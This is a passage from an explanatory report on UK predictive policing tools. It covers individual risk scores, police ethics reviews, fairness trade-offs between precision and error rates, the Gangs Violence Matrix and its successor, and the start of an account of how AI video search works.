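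If the force had focused on the 29 people on both lists, its precision would have risen from 37 to 45 per cent, but it would have missed 11 of the 24 who became violent. With so few people, chance could easily explain the difference between the last two rows. The team called the results preliminary and said the model was not ready to use.

On 1 July 2020 the committee voted unanimously to advise rejecting the project. According to the minutes published by West Midlands PCC (2020), it did so because the team had not shown how the model would improve on existing decisions or why its accuracy was good enough. The team also lacked detailed safeguards against injustice to young people, including the risks of racial disproportion and coercive interventions. One member complained that the committee kept raising the same concerns while the project was "being pushed forward no matter what", and several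 others agreed.

The committee could only advise, but the model never came into use. A November 2021 paper from West Midlands PCC (2022) lists it as paused. The committee also supported a tool for finding cases of modern slavery at the same meeting, with minor changes, and that tool went ahead. It was meant to spot victims and crimes that officers had missed in existing records, and an investigator can check what it finds straight away.

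The coding error might not have become public in a force without such a committee. The committee has met at least quarterly since 2019 and publishes its papers and minutes, according to *Ethical review to support responsible artificial intelligence (AI)*, a study of the committee based partly on 26 interviews. Avon and Somerset had much less outside scrutiny.

### At least 23 models in Avon and Somerset

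In June 2026, Wilding and Burgess gave the fullest account so far of Avon and Somerset's work in *Police built a sprawling crime-prediction machine. Some results couldn’t be trusted*, reported for Liberty Investigates and WIRED. They used hundreds of pages obtained under freedom of information law. Liberty, the parent organisation of Liberty Investigates, supports a man who is challenging the force, but much of the evidence comes from the police's own data and a review that two local councils commissioned.

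The force built at least 23 models to estimate, among other things, how likely people were to commit burglary, miss a court date, go missing or become a victim of domestic abuse. Some of the scores went into the Think Family Database, which the force and Bristol City Council launched in 2016. It holds records on nearly half a million people in Bristol, including police intelligence and information about housing, mental health, teenage pregnancy and free school meals. At an event in 2022, a police data scientist said he put all the data in a big bucket, stirred it and came out with "a lovely risk score for everybody".

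Two of the models were used to look for children at risk of exploitation, one sexual and one criminal. The force built the first using anonymised data from the charity Barnardo's on 1,000 children known to have suffered sexual abuse, and looked for other children like them. A child's score rose with persistent absence from school, mental health concerns or links to people the police considered vulnerable or dangerous. The second model, from 2019, also used rent arrears and free school meals. Researchers at Cardiff University had warned in 2018 that variables like these could stand in for poverty.

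At first the scores seemed plausible but not very useful. Gary Davies, who ran the council's side of the project, recalls that social workers already knew most of the children ranked at the top. Then the results got worse. The police wanted to score children in all five council areas the force covers, but talks about sharing data with the other councils stalled. The force stopped using Bristol's council data and relied on its own to treat every area alike.

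Police records cover children who have committed crimes or been victims of them, but miss much of what schools and social workers notice. Bristol staff found that children they knew to be vulnerable, including girls whom gangs were exploiting, no longer appeared on the lists. One staff member wrote that recent victims of sexual offences were scoring below people who had committed burglaries. Another used to check all 30 names on a list but gradually stopped because it took so long.

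The council had stopped using both models by June 2023, after staff described them as "not fit for operational use". The non-profit Social Finance reviewed the project that year and called risk scoring its weakest element. It found the rest of the database useful, because child protection staff could see records from several services in one place and sometimes respond sooner. The reviewers wanted to test the models but couldn't, because no one could find the source code or the list of variables. Neither the council nor the police seems to have kept a record of why they stopped using the models.

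Davies says his staff never relied on the scores. If so, the models did little harm or good. Debbie Watson, a University of Bristol professor who has studied the project since 2022, believes the scores seriously affected some young people. It may be impossible to find out who is right, because there is no code and there are no records of the decisions.

### Burglars, offenders and a bias check

Avon and Somerset also gave the reporters more than 36,000 performance scores for 13 models, covering 2017 to 2024. The reporters passed them to Eticas, a company that audits algorithms. Eticas found that most of the models had low precision. For more than three years, a model for predicting burglars had a precision below 10 per cent.

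Burglary is rare, so even 10 per cent could be many times better than picking names at random, but it would still be a poor reason for officers to knock on someone's door. The force says they never did, because it decided not to deploy the burglary model. According to a spokesperson, years of results exist only because an automatic audit kept running on an old file that nobody had deleted. That is plausible, though it means the force kept measuring a model it had rejected. The force did not keep the code of two models that Bristol's staff had used.

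The Offender Management App is in use, and the force designed it to hold data on around 300,000 people. A senior officer described what sounds very much like this app as a "league table" of the area's most dangerous criminals. In the latest audit figures, which the force provided in July 2025, the model's recall was about one in three and its precision was about three in four. At those rates, if 300 people on the app went on to offend, the model would flag 100 of them, miss 200, and wrongly flag about 33 others.

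That precision is far better than the burglary model's. How good it is depends on what counts as offending and how many people on the app would offend anyway, and Wilding and Burgess don't report either. In Durham, 60 per cent of arrested people offended again within two years, so it is not difficult to predict that someone with a recent arrest will commit some kind of offence, though predicting a serious one is much harder.

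The force also supplied a screenshot of its "bias check app", which compares the average risk scores of white people and people of colour. The comparison showed "no significant difference". Eticas objected that this doesn't test whether a model discriminates. Suppose the software flags ten people in each group, and the average scores are identical. If eight of the white people go on to offend but only five of the people of colour do, the software has wrongly flagged two white people and five people of colour. The app wouldn't detect this difference because it doesn't check who went on to offend. Eticas called the lack of more detailed tests by ethnicity, sex and social class "a significant omission".

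The force's ethics committee advised caution in 2016 and said the public must be told what the force was doing and why. It does not appear to have discussed predictive analytics after 2017. According to the force's website, a dedicated ethics group reviews every data science project. A spokesperson told the reporters that this group had never met, because no potential ethical issue had arisen with any model. It is unclear who, if not the group, would have checked the models for such issues.

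### John Pegram's challenge

John Pegram, who leads a police accountability group in Bristol, first heard of the Offender Management App in 2023, years after the force had created it. He suspected he was on it. He says police stopped him dozens of times as a mixed-race teenager in a largely white town. In 2017 officers arrested him at an anti-fascist protest for hitting a policeman in the face. The policeman conceded that it looked like an accident, but a court convicted Pegram of assault.

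In early 2024 he asked the force how it was using his data, and it refused to tell him. Months later, after he had hired solicitors, it confirmed that he was on the app. In 2025 it added that he had a profile but no risk score, because it had not linked him to any offence in the past two years. He still doesn't know what else the profile contains or whether it affects how officers treat him.

His lawyers told the force in July 2025 that he intended to bring a legal challenge. He wants his details removed and the whole programme scrapped. The force would not comment on the case, but said it was "identifying an independent party" to review its models. No court ruling was publicly known by early December 2026.

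The absence of a score could narrow his case, because a court may find it easier to judge a prediction that exists than one the force says it never made. But his experience shows how hard it is to challenge a score. A person has to know the system exists, suspect they are in it, and persist for months, probably with a lawyer.

A freedom of information reply has added to the confusion about whether the force still makes predictions. On 3 February 2026 someone asked whether it used predictive policing, including programmes that assess individuals' risk, and whether any such technology helped with stop and search. The denial in Avon and Somerset Police's undated reply, *Predictive policing technologies, facial recognition and AI* (2026), covers only stop and search. The sentence containing the words "We do not use predictive policing technology" ends "to aid in Stop and Search", and the force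 then refers the reader to its web page about data science and predictive analytics. Its audit data from the previous July also concerned a working model that predicts who will offend.

### The Ministry of Justice's homicide project

In April 2025 the campaign group Statewatch disclosed documents about what the Ministry of Justice had called the Homicide Prediction Project. Statewatch's *UK Ministry of Justice secretly developing murder prediction system* describes an agreement under which Greater Manchester Police would share data on between 100,000 and 500,000 people, including suspects, victims, witnesses and missing people. Some of the data concerned mental health, addiction, self-harm and disability, and officials expected these "health markers" to have "significant predictive power". The documents referred to "future operationalisation", which suggests that someone hoped to use the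 results.

The Ministry of Justice told Statewatch in November 2023 that the project was "for research purposes only" and would not affect anyone's journey through the justice system, an assurance Euronews (2025) also quoted. By the time the story broke, the ministry had given the project a milder name, "sharing data to improve risk assessment". In a Guardian article carried by Magzter, officials strongly denied Statewatch's claim that the project used data about people with no convictions.

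The ministry published the results on 16 December 2025 in the report by Setchi and colleagues, who work there. Everyone in the study had at least one conviction before 2015, which supports the officials' denial, at least for the models. Only about 8 per cent of the 274,811 people, or roughly 23,000, had any local police data, which came from the Greater Manchester and West Midlands forces. If Greater Manchester alone handed over data on at least 100,000 people, most of them were not in the study. So Statewatch could be right about what the police shared, and the officials could also be right about what the researchers analysed.

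The models predicted whether someone known to the probation service would be convicted of any serious non-sexual violence, not just murder, in the nine years from January 2015. In the group studied, 4.2 per cent were. The researchers began with over 1,500 variables from prison, probation and police records and cut them to 40 for the main models. They used an *explainable boosting machine*, which draws a separate curve for each factor, such as how risk changes with age, and adds up the values from the curves. Analysts can see how much each factor contributed to a person's score, which is difficult with a random forest of 509 trees.

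The model for men classified 93.5 per cent of records correctly when tested on data not used to train it, slightly less than a model that never flagged anyone would have. Its precision, the share of flagged men who were flagged correctly, was 18 per cent, four times the rate in the group as a whole. Precision for women was 4.5 per cent in the same test, based on a small number of cases. The newer method performed only slightly better than logistic regression, the standard statistical technique that the probation service already uses. On a combined measure of precision and recall for men, the newer method scored 0.139 and logistic regression scored 0.137, while guessing would score about 0.045.

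The prime minister's office had commissioned the work in 2021 to find out whether sharing police data would improve these predictions. The researchers found that adding local police records to the main model made no measurable difference, probably because they repeated what was already in the national records. However, the data was too limited to rule out a benefit. A model for men that used only local police data did about as well as the full model, though with a much wider margin of error.

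None of the health data ranked among the 100 most useful predictors for men, though psychological problems such as depression ranked eighth for women. Much of this data was self-reported and possibly out of date. Violence in prison was the most precise warning sign for men. Men under 25 who had assaulted prison staff were four times as likely as the average person in the study to be convicted of serious violence later.

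The homicide model remains research, and by early December 2026 no announcement of plans to use it had been found. But the ministry already scores people on probation for their risk of serious violence, and those scores help inform court reports and decisions about supervision. Setchi and colleagues recommend adding prison behaviour to the existing tools and considering the new method for the next version. "Research only" is accurate about this model, but its findings could still affect people through future versions of these tools.

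### What kept going wrong

Several of these models mostly found people whom the authorities already knew about. Even an accurate score can be useless if police use it to target someone who already has a probation officer, a social worker and a court date. The West Midlands team acknowledged that many of its model's highest-scoring people had already had a lot of contact with police, who in many cases had tried to prevent them from becoming violent. The model did produce different names from the reconstructed knife crime list, as only three of its top 100 were among the 65 people on that list. But the team thought that focusing on the highest scores would not necessarily be the best use of resources.

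None of the published results for these four projects shows that acting on a score prevented a crime or protected a child, and more accurate scores would not show this either. Kent Police had the same problem with its maps. A force could test whether acting on scores helps by taking people with similar scores, offering help to half of them at random, and comparing what happened to the two groups. Withholding help at random would be difficult to justify for people in immediate danger, but much easier when a scheme doesn't have enough places for everyone.

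The data also changed after the models were built. In Durham the pattern of offending shifted, and in Bristol the police removed the information that had made the scores plausible. A force therefore has to keep testing a model while using it. Someone other than the model's inventor also has to understand how it works. Elle Pearson, a researcher at Royal Holloway who interviewed more than a dozen police and council staff about the Avon and Somerset models, told Wilding and Burgess that one person was sometimes building scores that could affect hundreds of thousands of people.

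The West Midlands team concluded that a model should support officers' existing decisions, not replace them, and that checking one properly takes time. It also promised to explain errors more plainly. When it gave the committee a figure of 60.6 per cent for the modern slavery tool, a member took it for precision (the share of flags that are correct), and the team had to explain that it was recall (the share of true cases the tool finds). The committee asked the team to state in future how many people the tool would flag, how many of them would be flagged wrongly, and how many true cases it would miss. The team agreed to put these numbers on the tool's home page.

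West Midlands Police's separate data lab had hoped to predict violence from reports of tension in local communities. It found no usable connection between the two and abandoned the idea before building anything. The lab told the committee this in July 2020, and the committee praised it for stopping.

Avon and Somerset says it updates or turns off models when it finds problems, and that a police expert on the subject reviews each one before use. Davies, who has since retired from the council, told the reporters that his team had good intentions but lacked the capacity for the work. He also worries that staff will see a computer's answer and stop using their own judgement.

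Setchi and colleagues encourage police forces to keep trying. They suggest pooling data so that the models have enough cases to learn from. They also suggest limiting the models to people with convictions, because records of dropped charges and officers' suspicions could bias the results. V100, by contrast, counts unproven allegations. In 2025, West Midlands Police was testing two new scores, one for the harm caused by a person's current offending and one for the chance that a minor offender will move on to serious crime. Both had passed several rounds of ethics review, but neither was in use yet.

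## Do the predictions discriminate?

Every tool described so far starts from police records, and the police do not watch everyone equally closely. Amnesty International UK argues that this turns crime prediction into "automated racism". In February 2025 it published a report with that title and called on governments across the UK to ban predictive policing.

### Amnesty's report and the police reply

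Amnesty's researchers drew on freedom of information requests, police documents and interviews. They found that at least 33 UK forces had used predictive policing, according to Computer Weekly's *UK police forces ‘supercharging racism’ with predictive policing*. Of these, 32 had used place-based tools and 11 had used person-based ones, so about ten had used both. Amnesty's examples vary widely, from hotspot maps in the West Midlands to an Essex Police model that uses information about people's associates, mental health and drug use. They also include London's Gangs Violence Matrix, which had closed a year earlier.

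Amnesty's central argument is that police have long stopped, searched and arrested people in poor and minority neighbourhoods more often than elsewhere, so those people and places are overrepresented in police databases. Software that uses the databases then predicts more crime in those neighbourhoods, officers return, and their visits create more records. Amnesty also objects that scoring people before they have done anything undermines the presumption of innocence. Daragh Murray, a law lecturer whom Amnesty interviewed, said that applying general correlations to individuals amounts to stereotyping them.

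Some of Amnesty's claims go too far. Its chief executive, Sacha Deshmukh, said the systems decide who is a criminal "purely" on skin colour or social background. That is wrong, because most of the British models rely mainly on recorded offences, and the West Midlands team deliberately left race out. Such models can still be unfair, because arrests and postcodes can stand in for race.

Amnesty also cites an admission by West Midlands Police that its predictive mapping is wrong 80 per cent of the time. A precision of 20 per cent would be far better than PredPol's in Maidstone, which was 3 per cent at most. The comparison depends, however, on the size of the areas and the length of the forecast. An overall error rate also doesn't show whether the errors fall more heavily on one group.

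The National Police Chiefs' Council replied that the public would expect forces to concentrate on "areas with the most reported crime", and called hotspot patrols the bedrock of community policing. It acknowledged that stop and search can do harm, particularly to black people, and pointed to a national plan under which forces must explain or reform any racial disparity in how they use their powers. This is a reasonable defence of maps. But in its statement the council didn't mention tools that score named people, to which Amnesty's point about the presumption of innocence most clearly applies.

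A House of Lords committee had already warned in 2022 that crime prediction could create a "vicious circle", and the government answered that policing already had "a comprehensive network of checks and balances". Liberty's current campaign asks for something narrower than the ban Amnesty wants. It calls for independent testing before police use any AI on the public, monitoring afterwards, and a ban on systems found to be unsafe or discriminatory. These measures would require agreement on what makes a system discriminatory and how to recognise one.

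### How a forecast can confirm itself

The best-known demonstration of the feedback loop is *To predict and serve?* (2016), in which the statisticians Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran PredPol's published method on records of drug crime in Oakland, California. They compared the results with estimates of drug use based on a national health survey, which doesn't depend on whom the police catch. The estimates suggested that drug use was spread across the city and about as common among black residents as white ones. But the police records were concentrated in a few poorer, mostly non-white neighbourhoods, and the software sent its simulated patrols there. Black residents would have faced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents.

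Lum and Isaac then assumed that patrols would find some extra crime wherever the software sent them. As those crimes entered the records, the software rated the same places even higher. This was a simulation, and drug use is an extreme case because there is rarely a victim to report it.

In an invented example of the loop, two districts, East and West, have the same amount of crime. Police used to patrol East more, so it has 60 recorded crimes and West has 40. The force has 20 patrols a month, and each patrol finds one crime.

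If the force divides the patrols in proportion to the records, 12 go to East and 8 to West. They find 12 crimes in East and 8 in West, which brings the totals to 72 and 48. East still has 60 per cent of the recorded crime, so the new records seem to confirm the old ones, and the imbalance never corrects itself.

The result is worse if the force sends every patrol to the top-ranked district, because West then gets no new records, however much crime happens there. The last row of the table adds 100 reports a month from victims in each district.

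| Invented example | East's share of records at the start | After 1 month | After 12 months | East's share of patrols |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patrols divided in proportion to records | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| All patrols go to the top district | 60% | 67% | 88% | 100% |
| All patrols go to the top district, and victims report crimes too | 60% | 56% | 55% | 100% |

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2018), by Danielle Ensign and colleagues, models patrol decisions using an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each district. The police draw a ball to decide where to patrol, put it back, and add another of the same colour if the patrol finds a crime. If the districts have equal crime, the mix of colours settles at proportions that depend on the starting records and luck in the early draws. If one district has even slightly more crime, its colour eventually takes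 over almost completely, so nearly all patrols go there.

Their remedy is to give less weight to a crime found in a place where patrols were likely to go anyway. In the example, 12 crimes from 12 patrols and 8 crimes from 8 patrols are the same rate, so a force that compared the rates would see that East and West are equally bad. To do this, it has to record where its officers go and for how long, and keep sending some patrols to every district, because it can't calculate a rate for a district it never patrols.

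Some evidence from real policing is reassuring. Brantingham, Valasek and Mohler (2018) used the Los Angeles trial of PredPol to compare arrests on days when officers used the software's map with arrests on days when they used an analyst's. The ethnic mix of the people arrested did not differ significantly. Two of the three researchers had co-founded PredPol, but the random choice of map makes the comparison useful. It suggests that the software was no more discriminatory than the analysts, but it can't show that either was fair, because both started from the same police department's records.

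### Does it help that victims report most crimes?

The police chiefs' reply depends on the word "reported". A family whose house has been burgled will call the police whether or not a patrol car was nearby, so patrols don't create the record. This is the best answer to the feedback argument, but the last row of the table shows that it is only a partial one. Victims' reports soon outnumber the crimes that patrols find, and East's share of the records falls from 60 to 55 per cent. But East stays at the top of the ranking, so it still gets every patrol. Ensign and colleagues also concluded that victims' reports weaken the loop but don't remove it unless the software corrects for what patrols find. If the software ignored the patrols' discoveries and dropped old records, East and West would soon be level.

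The reply works well for burglary and car theft, partly because insurers usually want a police report. It fails for possession of drugs or weapons, which officers mostly discover by searching people. This matters for the knife crime map from the Home Office, which wants forces to use stop and search in the hotspots. If such a map counted possession, as the Leeds team's public app does, every knife an officer found would make the hotspot look worse in the next version, whereas the searches will barely affect a map that counts only stabbings and robberies at knifepoint.

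Even crimes with victims enter the records only if someone reports them. People who distrust the police may not call, so the map makes their neighbourhood look safer than it is and they get less protection. This under-policing is also a form of discrimination. More generally, RUSI warns that selectively recorded data can lead predictive models to learn incorrect patterns.

Victims' reports help much less with person-based prediction. A burglary victim can say which house was burgled but rarely who did it. Who becomes a suspect depends on whom officers stop, whom they already know and which leads they follow. The models in Durham and the West Midlands also counted intelligence reports, many of which police officers write. V100 is a partial exception, because women accusing a violent partner can usually name him.

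### Why "fair" has more than one meaning

Even with perfect records, people can disagree about whether a prediction is fair. Suppose a model scores 1,000 people in each of two ethnic groups. In group X, 20 per cent will offend, and in group Y, 10 per cent will. The model has 50 per cent precision and 60 per cent recall in both groups.

| Invented example | Group X | Group Y |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People who will offend | 200 | 100 |
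| Offenders the model flags (recall 60%) | 120 | 60 |
| Everyone the model flags (precision 50%) | 240 | 120 |
| People flagged wrongly | 120 | 60 |
| People who will not offend | 800 | 900 |
| Share of non-offenders flagged wrongly | 15% | 6.7% |

In the table, half of the people flagged in each group will offend, so the police could fairly say that a flag means the same thing in both groups. But the table also shows that a man in group X who will never commit a crime is more than twice as likely to be flagged as a similar man in group Y, and he could reasonably call that discrimination.

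This is not a flaw that better programming could fix. For any group, the numbers obey this formula, in which the offending rate is the share of the group who will offend:

share of non-offenders flagged = recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision × offending rate ÷ (1 − offending rate)

The share of non-offenders flagged is 0.6 × 1 × 0.25 = 0.15 for group X and 0.6 × 1 × 0.111 = 0.067 for group Y. If precision and recall are the same in both groups, these shares differ whenever the offending rates differ, unless precision is 100 per cent.

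A force could set a different threshold, the score at which the model flags someone, for each group. A higher threshold for group X would flag fewer innocent people but miss more offenders. Suppose it cut the wrong flags to 53, or 6.6 per cent of non-offenders (almost the same as in group Y), and the correct flags from 120 to 90. Recall and precision, which had been equal in the two groups, would then differ. Recall would be 45 per cent in group X and 60 per cent in group Y, and precision would be 63 per cent in group X and 50 per cent in group Y. The force would also be openly applying a different standard to each ethnic group, and the people whom group X's offenders go on to attack would have less protection.

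Americans argued about this in 2016. The news organisation ProPublica found that COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, had rated 45 per cent of black defendants who did not reoffend as higher risk, compared with 23 per cent of white ones. The company behind COMPAS replied that its scores were about equally precise for both groups. Researchers including Alexandra Chouldechova and Jon Kleinberg then proved that, outside special cases like those above, no score can have both equal precision and equal error rates across groups.

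So someone has to choose which kind of equality matters most, and the choice should depend on what happens to the people flagged. If a flag leads to an offer of a mentor or a drug treatment place, the worst mistake is to overlook people who need one, so equal recall seems more important. If it leads to police searches and visits, the share of innocent people flagged should count for more.

Another difficulty is that the police see only arrests, charges and convictions, not true offending rates. Suppose a model flags 100 people in each of two groups, and 50 of those flagged in each group offend. If officers watch group X closely and catch 40 of its 50 offenders, but catch only 20 of the 50 in group Y, the model's precision would appear to be 40 per cent for X and 20 per cent for Y, when it is actually 50 per cent for both. Testing the model against serious crimes that victims report would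 reduce this problem but not remove it.

### The Gangs Violence Matrix

The fullest British evidence on discrimination concerns the Gangs Violence Matrix, which the Metropolitan Police ran from 2012 to 2024. The force created it after the 2011 riots to identify people at risk of committing gang violence or becoming victims of it. Each of London's 32 boroughs kept its own list, and headquarters combined them. A formula used crime reports and intelligence to give each person a harm score, which placed them in a red, amber or green band.

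People chose who went on the list, and the formula ranked them. According to routineactivity, a blog about police data analysis, it was enough for two agencies to label someone a gang member. The Mayor of London's *Mayor publishes Gangs Matrix review* (2018) reports that 38 per cent of those listed at any one time had a harm score of zero. It also found that 80 per cent were black, three-quarters were under 25, and people stayed on the list for more than two years on average.

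In November 2018 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, ordered the force to change how it used the Matrix. As the legal news site Local Government Lawyer reported, the ICO found that:

- the Matrix did not clearly separate victims of gang crime from perpetrators
- some boroughs kept informal lists of people they had removed, so police went on monitoring people who were no longer active in gangs
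- the force shared data with outside bodies without distinguishing high-risk people from low-risk ones
- for several years nobody at the centre had effectively supervised or audited the data
- there was no equality impact assessment, so the force could not show that it had considered discrimination

The ICO accepted that fighting gang violence was a valid purpose, but wrote in *Metropolitan Police gangs matrix* that the way the force was doing it "was unlawful". Liberty's lawyers say the force shared the details of people on the list with schools, housing providers and benefits officials, which put those people at risk of exclusion or eviction.

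The force removed 374 people from the list after the ICO's investigation and the mayor's review, according to BBC News' *Met Police remove 374 names from gangs matrix*. By December 2021 the list was down to 1,933 people, about half its 2017 peak, but black people still made up 80 per cent of it.

### Was the Matrix biased, or were the crimes unequal?

The Mayor's Office for Policing and Crime (MOPAC), which oversees the force, tried to find out. MOPAC's *Review of the Metropolitan Police Service Gangs Violence Matrix* (2022) compares the under-25s on the list with other young Londoners:

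| Under-25s in London, 2021 | Share who were black |
| --- | --- |
| Whole population | 22% |
| Stopped and searched | 40% |
| Charged or otherwise proceeded against for drug possession | 41% |
| For knife crime | 51% |
| For murder | 67% |
| For personal robbery | 69% |
| For firing a lethal gun | 75% |
| On the Gangs Violence Matrix | 76% |

Black people were on the Matrix at about three and a half times the level expected from their share of the population. The gap is only seven percentage points when the comparison is with people proceeded against for robbery, and there is almost none when it is with gun attacks. The answer therefore depends almost entirely on the comparison group. Robbery and shootings seem more relevant to gang violence than drug possession does, but the police also identified and pursued the people in these groups, so the figures may contain some of the same bias.

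The pattern also varied by borough. In Islington, 52 per cent of the young people on the Matrix were black, compared with 91 per cent of robbery suspects. In Bexley, 95 per cent were black, compared with 33 per cent of robbery suspects. Bexley had only 14 under-25s on its list in December 2021, so a few names could change its figure a good deal. But in 25 of the 32 boroughs, the black share was higher on the Matrix than among robbery suspects.

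MOPAC then used regression, a statistical method that estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant. Having been a robbery suspect made a person 4.8 times as likely to be on the Matrix, offending in groups 4.2 times and being male 3.8 times. Being black made a person 1.9 times as likely, after allowing for age, sex and recorded offending, while being Asian roughly halved the likelihood.

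This is the strongest statistical evidence that ethnicity itself affected who was listed, but it isn't conclusive. The model explained only about 30 per cent of the variation in who was on the list. It may have missed genuine signs of gang involvement that were more common among the black suspects, which would make 1.9 too high. Or 1.9 may be too low, because several of the factors the model held constant, such as the number of times police had suspected someone, could reflect biased policing. MOPAC concluded that "ethnicity cannot be ruled out".

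The mayor's office also found that people on the Matrix committed fewer crimes and were victims less often, and that the lower offending continued after they came off it. If the Matrix caused this, being listed helped some of them. But people tend to be listed at a bad point in their lives, and most young offenders grow out of crime, so their offending might have fallen anyway. The office's researchers said they had allowed for ageing, but Awate Suleiman, a musician who challenged the Matrix in court, did not believe them.

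### The 2022 settlement

Suleiman had feared for years that he was on the Matrix. Police had repeatedly arrested him for offences he had not committed, and he spent more than 30 months asking the force whether he was listed. After he began legal proceedings, it finally told him that he was not.

Liberty brought the case in February 2022 for Suleiman and the campaign group UNJUST UK, arguing that the Matrix discriminated against black people. The High Court was due to hear it in the week of 14 November, but the force settled first, as Computer Weekly's *Met police removes nearly two thirds of people from Gangs Matrix* reported. The force removed more than 1,100 people in the green band, 65 per cent of everyone on the list, and promised to redesign the Matrix completely. It also agreed to tell people who asked whether they had been listed, unless one of a few specified exceptions applied.

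Liberty and the Metropolitan Police described the outcome differently. Liberty's *Met to overhaul ‘racist’ Gangs Matrix after landmark legal challenge* (2022) says the force admitted that the Matrix was unlawful and breached the right to private life. The Metropolitan Police's *Gangs Violence Matrix to be redesigned as focus on tackling violence continues* (2022) does not use the word "unlawful". The force wrote that the Matrix had been effective but lacked the public's full confidence, and that disproportionality remained. Even on Liberty's account, the breach that the force admitted concerned privacy. The case never reached a hearing, so no judge decided whether the ethnic imbalance amounted to unlawful discrimination.

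### The Violence Harm Assessment

The Metropolitan Police closed the Matrix on 13 February 2024. *Met to use Violence Harm Assessment to identify most harmful individuals* announced that the force would use the Violence Harm Assessment (VHA) "instead", although the force says on its website that the VHA does not replace its earlier gang tools. The VHA is an older internal tool that the force adapted. It covers violence generally, mostly in public places, and is not limited to gang members.

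According to the Metropolitan Police, the VHA scores people mainly from crime reports about knife crime, gun crime, aggravated burglary and homicide. The weights come from the Cambridge Crime Harm Index and a similar scale from the Office for National Statistics. A report's score falls by a third every 12 months, so a score of 900 falls to 600 after one year and 400 after two. V100 removes an allegation after a year. Officers can add intelligence, which scores more if it is more reliable. Having a friend or relative on the list is not enough to put someone on it.

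In Liberty's *Harms of Gangs Matrix set to be repeated, groups warn* (2024), published on the day the Matrix closed, the campaigners predicted that the new system would discriminate in the same way. The force now publishes regular figures on who is listed, and the latest come from the Metropolitan Police's *Violence Harm Assessment figures* (2026):

| | Gangs Violence Matrix, October 2021 | Violence Harm Assessment, July 2026 |
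| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 2,012 | 1,632 |
| Black | 80% | 62% as described by officers; 45% as people describe themselves |
| Under 18 | 8% (154 people) | 28% (452 people) |
| In custody or prison | 37% | 23% |

The black share appears to be lower on the VHA than on the Matrix, but how much lower depends on whether officers or the people listed describe their ethnicity. Officers recorded 1,009 people on the VHA as black, but 733 described themselves that way. Another 178 described themselves as having a mixed or multiple ethnic background, and 243 had no stated ethnicity. If the Matrix figures relied on officers' descriptions, the fair comparison is between 80 per cent on the Matrix and 62 per cent on the VHA. By either measure, the black share of the VHA is well above the black share of the population, which is 22 per cent even among under-25s.

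The increase in children has attracted much less attention. The VHA lists almost three times as many under-18s as the Matrix did in 2021, although it lists fewer people overall. This may be partly because the force had been removing children from the Matrix after the 2018 criticism. A score that gives more weight to recent violence will also tend to pick out teenagers. The VHA also changes fast, with 770 people joining and 710 leaving between March and July 2026.

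The force says that in most cases it will not be able to tell people that they are on the VHA, and that it considers requests for personal data one by one. It tells prosecutors when the VHA has led to police action but does not give them the list. In *Crimes of Violence*, a written answer to Parliament, Jones (2025) said that the Home Office was "not responsible for the database" and referred the questioner to the force's own figures.

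### Are officers any fairer without a formula?

Defenders of these tools say that critics compare them with an ideal that doesn't exist. Without them, officers would still have to decide whom to watch, and their judgement can be prejudiced too. The routineactivity blog argues that people can examine, challenge and change a model, but that this is much harder for decisions "made in the minds of many practitioners".

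There are good reasons to doubt that unaided officers are fair. According to the Home Office's *Police use of force statistics, England and Wales*, forces other than the Metropolitan Police used force on black people at 3.4 times the rate for white people in the year to March 2025, up from 3.2 the year before. That gap alone doesn't prove prejudice, since the situations may have differed. MOPAC (2026) provides more direct evidence from a study of the written reasons London officers gave for stopping and searching people. When officers carried out more searches, their reasons got noticeably worse for black people but not for white people. They also used the word "violence" more often about black people, even for the same type of stop. MOPAC estimated that better reasons could reduce the racial disparity in searches by 11 to 19 per cent.

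The Matrix gives the defenders some support. Its least defensible part was the human decision to call someone a gang member, which put people with a harm score of zero on the list. The VHA requires people to meet set scoring criteria, and the proportion of people listed who are black seems to have fallen. But the force also switched from looking for gang members to looking for violent people in general, so the new criteria may not be the reason for the fall.

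The defence has limits. Officers' decisions can be audited if they write them down, as MOPAC's study of searches shows. A formula often adds to officers' judgement instead of replacing it, because officers wrote many of the records it uses and decide what to do with the names it produces. A badly chosen predictor also affects everyone the force scores, whereas a prejudiced sergeant affects one team, although correcting the predictor helps everyone at once.

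A rule that can be audited is only better if someone audits it. Bristol's reviewers had no code to test, Avon and Somerset's bias check didn't account for who went on to offend, and the published V100 assessment omits its ethnic breakdown. For the VHA, the force publishes the ethnicity of the people listed, and MOPAC used a regression to examine who got onto the Matrix. None of these gives precision, recall or the share of innocent people flagged for each ethnic group, so they can't show whether a tool makes more mistakes about black people than white people.

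The Metropolitan Police could start with the VHA. The force could take everyone who was on the list a year ago, along with people whose scores fell just short, and count how many in each ethnic group have since been named by victims or witnesses as suspects in a serious attack. If the black people on the list were much less likely to have been named than the white people, their scores would probably be overstating the danger they pose. This count would be more informative than another table of who is on the list, though it would need careful interpretation, because the VHA can lead to police action that prevents some attacks, and witnesses can be prejudiced.

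## How does AI video search work, and how reliable is it?

Officers can check a video match in seconds, so they soon notice a false one. But they watch only the clips that the software picks out, so they may never notice that it has missed the person they are looking for.

In *The Commissioner's full speech on the Met's use of technology*, Rowley said London has around one million CCTV cameras. He added that officers often still have to collect recordings in person, sometimes on CDs. Video search speeds up the viewing of this footage but not its collection.

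### From raw footage to a list of clips

Most products go through the same steps. The software first converts the footage to a common format, because camera makers use many different file types. Someone also has to align the timestamps from different cameras. If the clock on a shop's camera runs 12 minutes fast, a suspect can appear to be at the till at the same time as another camera shows him across town.

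Next, a neural network trained on labelled pictures looks for people and vehicles in each frame. It draws a box around each one and gives the box a confidence score. The software discards boxes with low scores, so it may miss a person who is distant, half hidden or badly lit, and no later search will find them.

The software then links the boxes into *tracks*, each of which records one person or vehicle passing one camera. If a camera records ten frames a second, a person who takes 20 seconds to cross the picture appears in 200 frames. The software predicts where each box should be in the next frame and links it to the box that fits best. When a man walks behind a bus, the software may start a second track as he comes out. Crowds also cause mistakes, because when two people cross paths the software may swap them, so that half of one person's track shows the other.

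The software can make the tracks searchable by attaching tags, such as "blue jacket", "rucksack" or "walking left". Tags are quick to search, but they cover only things the developer thought of. Many products therefore also turn each track into an *embedding*, a list of several hundred numbers that a neural network calculates from the pictures. Developers train the network until pictures of the same person get similar lists. For typed queries, they use a network trained on captioned pictures, which gives similar lists to a picture and a sentence that describes it. The surveillance company Synectics gives the example of asking for all footage of children in a blue sweater and a cap with a yellow backpack.

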